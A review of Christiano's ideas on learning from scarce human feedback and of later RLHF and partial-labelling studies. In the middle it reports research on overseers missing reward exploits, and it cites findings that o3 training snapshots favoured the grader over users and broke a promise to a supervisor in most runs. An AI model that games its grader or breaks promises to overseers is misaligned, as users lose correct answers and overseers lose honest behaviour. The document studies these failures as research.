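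The overseer can often observe the result of only one of the two actions, since Alice either drinks the coffee or doesn't. The overseer then has to guess the other result, which brings back some of the noise. Comparisons also can't correct an error that favours one of the actions. For example, an overseer who mistakes a copied drawing for an original will always prefer it to a drawing that really is original.

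A reward covering everything people care about, including long-term consequences, may be far too complicated to compute quickly, which tempts engineers to use a simple proxy instead. Christiano thought the proxy should serve only as a hint, with the complicated reward still defining the task. The agent can learn mostly from the hint early in training, which then gradually gives more weight to the real reward.

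The count of visible dirty plates is a useful hint while the kitchen robot is learning to pick things up. If the robot starts hiding plates, later training on the owner's inspections should correct this. Christiano doesn't say how quickly to shift the weight from the hint to the inspections, and a habit learned from the hint may take many inspections to remove.

He also sets a more realistic standard than a perfect reward, requiring only that the reward capture people's preferences "for all that the agent can tell". If two outcomes have the same expected reward, the agent should be unable to predict which one people would prefer. A robot that can't distinguish a valuable plate from a cheap one doesn't need a reward that distinguishes them. But as agents learn to make more distinctions, the reward has to reflect more of them, and the overseer again has to know what the agent knows.

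### Flaws that training finds by itself

Christiano leaves security to an appendix, as one of the harder problems. A powerful agent may look for actions that exploit errors in its reward. He mainly hoped that an overseer smarter than the agent, and able to see some of its thinking, would notice the agent planning an attack.

A commenter objected that the agent may have no deceptive plan for the overseer to notice. The agent may be thinking about something unrelated, in a way that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation. Training rewards that way of thinking and makes it more common. Natural selection produced a similar result in some orchids, which attract wasps by resembling female wasps without intending to deceive them.

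Another commenter replied that the overseer could inspect the whole sequence of models that training produces. If an attack takes many training steps to develop, a trusted earlier version, strengthened by running many copies, could check later versions for signs of it. The developers would then go back to a point before the attack began and retrain. This depends on training changing the model gradually and on the overseer recognising a developing attack.

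The objector doubted both conditions. Future training methods might make sudden jumps, and even a crude search could eventually find every flaw with enough computing power. The other commenter conceded that how to look for attacks was "still a very open question". The objection seems right about Christiano's original hope, since watching for bad intentions can't catch an error made without them.

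Recent evidence suggests training can also produce models that do take account of their judge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that the grader, the automated process that scores answers, rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

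Such examples don't show how common the behaviour is, and a model that serves its users usually acts just like one that serves its grader. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents according to which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is the difference between the copies:

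grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when users prefer it

The documents need to describe a conflict between what the grader likes and what somebody else likes, because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too and adopt the style for their sake. Other versions of the test replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law.

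Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more strongly later in training, while their preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets, but results were mixed on the other two. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

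They then applied the method to honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it could finish its task only with that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
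| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents. The rate changed much more when the snapshot believed the grader rewarded honesty, falling to 9%. A similar pattern appeared when the task was to falsify a report. These snapshots are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the results cover a narrow range of tasks, but they are good evidence that a model's honesty can depend on what it believes its judge rewards.

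Training a model to cheat also increased the gap. In one coding test, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit its tests, but only from 2 to 15 for a version of Kimi K2.5. The shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), attributes the smaller rise to that model's weaker tendency to cheat.

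Christiano assumes an agent that maximises its reward, and asks what reward would make this safe. The late snapshot is closer to such an agent than the early one, so errors in its judge's opinion would do more harm. A better judge would help during training, but a model that behaves well only to satisfy a judge may have no reason to keep doing so once it believes nobody is judging.

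## From human comparisons in 2017 to language models in 2026

Christiano tested his ideas about scarce feedback after he joined OpenAI in 2017. With colleagues there and at DeepMind, he trained agents to play video games and control simulated robots without showing them the true reward. The team used the evaluator idea from *Efficient feedback*, training a reward model on people's judgements.

### How comparisons become a reward

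Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and ordinary reinforcement learning changes its policy to increase the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls them equally good, or says that they can't be compared.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far, and the agent then uses the updated version.

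A comparison doesn't contain a number, so the method needs a formula that connects rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the total predicted rewards in clips A and B, then

P(person prefers A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If the totals are 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B, the model predicts that a person will choose A with a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Training then raises the predicted reward of the clip the person chooses and lowers the other's, and the change is larger if the model had given that choice a lower probability. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Chess ratings work similarly.

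People also make careless mistakes. If the totals differ by 10, the formula gives the worse clip about one chance in 22,000 of being chosen, so a single slip could badly distort the reward model. The researchers therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of either choice never falls below 5%.

### What a few hours of feedback achieved

The researchers removed other clues about the goal. Some robot tasks normally end an episode when the robot falls over, which could teach an agent that falling is bad even if it never sees a reward, so the modified versions did not end episodes this way.

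On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary training with the true reward. Human comparisons were half to fully as useful as those from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, except on one task, where they were more useful. The instructions for that task told people to prefer a robot standing upright, which was a good hint for learning it.

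Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents improved on most of them but often did worse than agents trained on the game's score. In Q\*bert the agent never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's score. An untrained agent rarely passes another car by chance, but people rewarded any progress towards passing one.

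A typical comparison took a person 3 to 5 seconds, and each experiment with human feedback took 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward function.

For an Atari game, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimated costs of about $25 for computing and $36 for 5,000 comparisons at the US minimum wage, so reducing the feedback further would have saved little money. But these labels were far cheaper than the ones that worried Christiano in his essays. Contractors read one or two sentences of instructions and compared video clips lasting a few seconds, rather than spending an hour inspecting a kitchen. The experiments are strong evidence that relatively few judgements can be enough when people can recognise good behaviour at a glance.

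To test which parts of the method mattered, the researchers also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. The agents did badly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. This is a form of over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the predicted reward while the true reward falls. The agent reaches situations that the early comparisons didn't cover, and nobody corrects the reward model's mistakes there. The result supports Christiano's earlier argument in *Efficient feedback* that old ratings become less useful as a system changes.

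The same tests partly answered his question about whether people should give scores or comparisons. On the robot tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons worked much better than one trained on exact scores, probably because the scores varied so widely that they were hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

Active learning had mixed results. The researchers trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons, then showed people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this worked less well than choosing pairs at random. The researchers called their method a crude approximation and thought it would be better to estimate how valuable each answer would be.

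### The influence of the essays

The idea of learning from human ratings or preferences predates Christiano's essays. Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work by Riad Akrour and co-authors from 2012 and 2014. Their way of asking for comparisons closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and co-authors. W. Bradley Knox's TAMER system had also fitted a reward model to human feedback, for tasks an agent could learn fairly quickly.

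The main advance in 2017 was scale. Akrour's group had worked on small problems with hand-designed features, and had asked people to compare whole runs. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead, which let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time.

The 2017 paper doesn't cite any of the essays. It cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on misspecified rewards, not on semi-supervised reinforcement learning. It cites Finn and colleagues as an example of reward learning with large neural networks.

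The best evidence that the essays mattered is Christiano's own account in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), which traces his work on the subject from a first post in 2015 to the OpenAI project. He recalls that before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought training with expensive human evaluations was impractical. He wanted to show that the basic method worked so that researchers would take an interest in its deeper problems. He had considered using simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people.

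The essays and the experiments share an author and an aim, but there is no direct evidence that the semi-supervised proposal shaped the 2017 algorithm. Christiano thought somebody would have developed RLHF eventually.

### Language models with only some of the labels

OpenAI finished its first project using RLHF on language models in 2019, and the method has since become a standard way to train them to follow human preferences. For mathematics and programming, developers also use rewards that a computer can calculate, for example by comparing an answer with the answer key, so the label that is hard to obtain is often the correct answer.

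Several recent studies examine how many of these labels a language model needs. In *TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) and *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), models trained on maths questions, only some of which came with answers. *MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also covers general knowledge and programming. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) deals with tasks that have no answer key.

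| Study | Share labelled | Treatment of the rest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraPO, by Yang and colleagues | 4,000 of 16,000 questions | The model's majority answer serves as the label if the question seems reliable | 45.6% on maths tests, compared with 45.5% using 45,000 labelled questions |
| MemReward, by Luo and colleagues | 20% of attempts | A network that links similar questions predicts the reward | 96.6% and 97.3% of the score with full labelling, on two models |
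| CARE, by Wang and colleagues | 20% of questions | The majority answer serves as the label for the most reliable questions, and training skips the others | 90% to 98% of the score with full labelling, on three models |
| Ye and Benton | A third to a tenth of the expert grades that full supervision uses | A regularly updated reward model gives the score | Matches full supervision on two tasks |

These problems resemble the one Christiano posed in 2016, but the studies have little direct connection to his essay. Yang and colleagues cite Finn and colleagues, while Ye and Benton cite the 2017 paper. The other two studies cite neither work.

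### When to trust the model's own answer

TraPO and CARE both use pseudo-labels. The model answers a question several times, and if nobody has supplied the correct answer, the most common answer serves as the label. Training then rewards every attempt that gives that answer.

Training a model on its own majority answers is risky because the majority can be wrong. If nine of sixteen attempts give the same wrong number, training reinforces those nine, and next time twelve may give it. Wang and colleagues found that models trained only on majority answers improved for a while and then quickly got worse. Training stayed stable when the researchers left out the questions with wrong majority answers. The problem resembles that of the robot pressing its own reward button, since the agent supplies the evidence of its own success.

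Yang and colleagues' method, TraPO, uses changes in each question's pass rate during training to decide which majority answers to trust. The pass rate is the share of attempts that are correct, or, for an unlabelled question, the share that agree with the majority answer. TraPO records these rates each time training goes through the questions, and compares each unlabelled question's history with the average history of the trusted questions, which at first are just the labelled ones.

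TraPO measures the similarity of two pass-rate histories by the cosine of the angle between them, so a perfect match scores 1. If the average pass rate on trusted questions rises from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6, an unlabelled question that goes from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7 scores 0.997. One that stays at 0.9, perhaps because the model was confidently wrong from the start, scores 0.93, and one that falls from 0.6 to 0.2 scores 0.71. The algorithm trains on the questions with the highest scores and any others above a fixed threshold.

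A wrong answer that steadily gains support would also score highly, but the test seems to work on average. With 1,000 labelled questions, adding 3,000 unlabelled ones raised the average score on maths tests from 39.4% to 42.6%, while the best simple combination of labels and pseudo-labels reached 40.0%.

With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled questions, TraPO scored practically the same overall in maths as ordinary training with 45,000 labels, and higher on three tests outside maths (59.7% to 57.3%). Yang and colleagues write that TraPO does better on all benchmarks, but in their own results it is slightly behind on two maths competitions. Ordinary training on the same 4,000 labels reached 43.1% in maths, so the unlabelled questions added 2.5 percentage points, about as much as another 41,000 labels did.

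### Which answers are worth buying

TraPO uses a fixed set of labelled questions, while CARE chooses which questions to label during training by estimating how much a correct answer would change what the model learns.

CARE's training method compares attempts at the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. Wang and colleagues calculate the advantages once with the correct answer and once with the majority answer, which serves as the pseudo-label. The distance between the two lists of advantages measures how misleading the pseudo-label is.

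For example, suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question and five agree on a wrong answer. If the other three are correct, the distance is 5.7, the largest possible, because the pseudo-label encourages exactly what the correct answer would discourage. If only one attempt is correct, the distance is 4.9. If none is correct, it is 2.8, because the correct answer would stop the wrong answer from being reinforced but there would be no correct attempt to reinforce instead. By this measure, labels are most valuable when some of the model's attempts are correct but more of them agree on a wrong answer.

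Calculating this distance requires knowing the correct answer, so CARE estimates it with two small classifiers. Their inputs include the length of the attempts, the spread of answers and the model's internal activity. The first classifier estimates whether the majority answer is correct, and CARE keeps the questions whose majority answers look most reliable. For the remaining questions, the second classifier estimates how many of the outvoted attempts are correct, which determines the distance. CARE then requests labels for the questions with the largest estimated distances and drops the rest from training. The new labels also help train the classifiers.

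### Written feedback from an expert

Ye and Benton studied tasks where only a skilled judge can say how good the work is. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment. The judge was a stronger language model, Claude Opus, which wrote detailed comments and gave each piece a score.

When the expert scored every piece of work, the average score rose by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the research plans. This took on the order of 100,000 graded samples. Beyond a certain point the models' output became repetitive, so Ye and Benton manually stopped training and used the score at that point as their measure of full supervision.

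Over-optimisation occurred when Ye and Benton used the original small model as its own reward model, with the same grading instructions as the expert. The scores the expert gave rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred training steps. Even the best version before the fall achieved only 8% of the possible improvement for stories and 39% for research plans.

Their most successful method keeps correcting the reward model:

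1. The expert grades between 3,000 and 20,000 pieces of work from the untrained model, depending on the version of the method, and the reward model trains on the written comments and scores.
2. The writing model trains on the reward model's scores for a few hundred steps.
3. The expert grades a fresh batch of the writing model's current work.
4. The reward model trains on these new grades, and the cycle repeats.

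This matched full supervision using a third of the expert samples for stories and a tenth for research plans. With up to 20 times fewer samples, the story writer still achieved about 80% of the improvement.

The written comments made a large difference. A reward model trained only on the expert's numbers, with as many samples as the most successful version, led to over-optimisation within 200 steps in every round. In a smaller experiment, comments without numbers worked as well as comments with numbers. A score of 60 shows only that a story is mediocre, while a comment can identify a fault, such as a predictable ending, that other stories may share.

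The savings might be different with human experts, whose opinions are likely to vary more than Claude's. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice. Because they measured success by the expert's score, their results can't reveal flaws the expert misses, and a copied story that fooled Claude Opus would count as an improvement.

### Does choosing the labels help?

Ye and Benton found no benefit from active learning, although CARE's success suggests that it is very useful. They tried selecting work that the reward model graded inconsistently, and work on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method made the reward model agree with the expert more than random selection did.

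This may be partly because uncertainty is a poor guide to how useful a label is. Wang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing 20% of the questions. The table shows average maths test scores for three sizes of the Qwen3 model, with sizes in billions of parameters.

| Labels | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, majority answers only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
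| 20% with the most divided answers | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20% with the largest true distance | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20% chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All questions | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labeling the questions on which the model's answers were most divided worked about as well as labeling random questions, and neither was clearly better than using no labels. Selecting questions by the true distance helped the two larger models, but this requires knowing every answer in advance.

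CARE did better still, even though it can only estimate the distance. This is probably because it also drops questions with unreliable majority answers, which the other methods in the table train on. Much of its advantage may therefore come from avoiding bad pseudo-labels rather than from choosing good labels. But performance fell when Wang and colleagues replaced the second classifier's choices with random ones, so the selection contributes something.

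Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, because Ye and Benton also tried selecting by disagreement with the expert, which is close to the distance used in CARE. The two studies also use labels differently. In CARE, a correct answer directly replaces a possibly wrong reward for that question. Ye and Benton tested selection only when they put five to ten graded examples, or a marking guide based on them, into the reward model's instructions. Results differed more between two sets of instructions based on the same examples than between selection methods, which could have hidden a small benefit from selection. They didn't test selection with their more successful method, retraining the reward model.

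The 2017 experiments also used labels to improve a reward model, which then scored all the unlabeled behavior. For that purpose, labeling an ordinary example may be as useful as labeling one the model is uncertain about. For example, a kitchen robot's reward model may be very uncertain about a kitchen with the fridge lying on its side, but the owner's label won't help much if a good robot never tips over the fridge.

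Experiments with simulated robots and mazes support this explanation. In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) tested ways to choose which rewards to reveal in a fixed set of recorded behaviour. In the largest maze, reaching 95% of the performance possible with every reward required labelling 2.88% of the recorded positions when they were chosen at random and 2.79% when they were chosen by uncertainty. Their own method, which combines uncertainty with whether a position leads towards places that seem valuable, required only 0.15%. Uncertainty alone helped much more with a running robot, reducing the share from 7.06% to 2.49%, but the combined method reduced it to 0.71%.

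The earlier *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) also found that the best selection method depended on the task. The most useful rewards kept an agent on a good path or helped it return to one after a mistake. Random selection sometimes worked surprisingly well, particularly when important situations were rare in the recorded data.

Expert labels on randomly chosen work are also useful for checking progress. When Ye and Benton improved the reward model by revising its instructions, they used most of their expert grades to compare versions of those instructions and to check whether the expert's scores had started to fall. They chose work for these checks at random by default, because unusually difficult work would have misrepresented the model's average performance.
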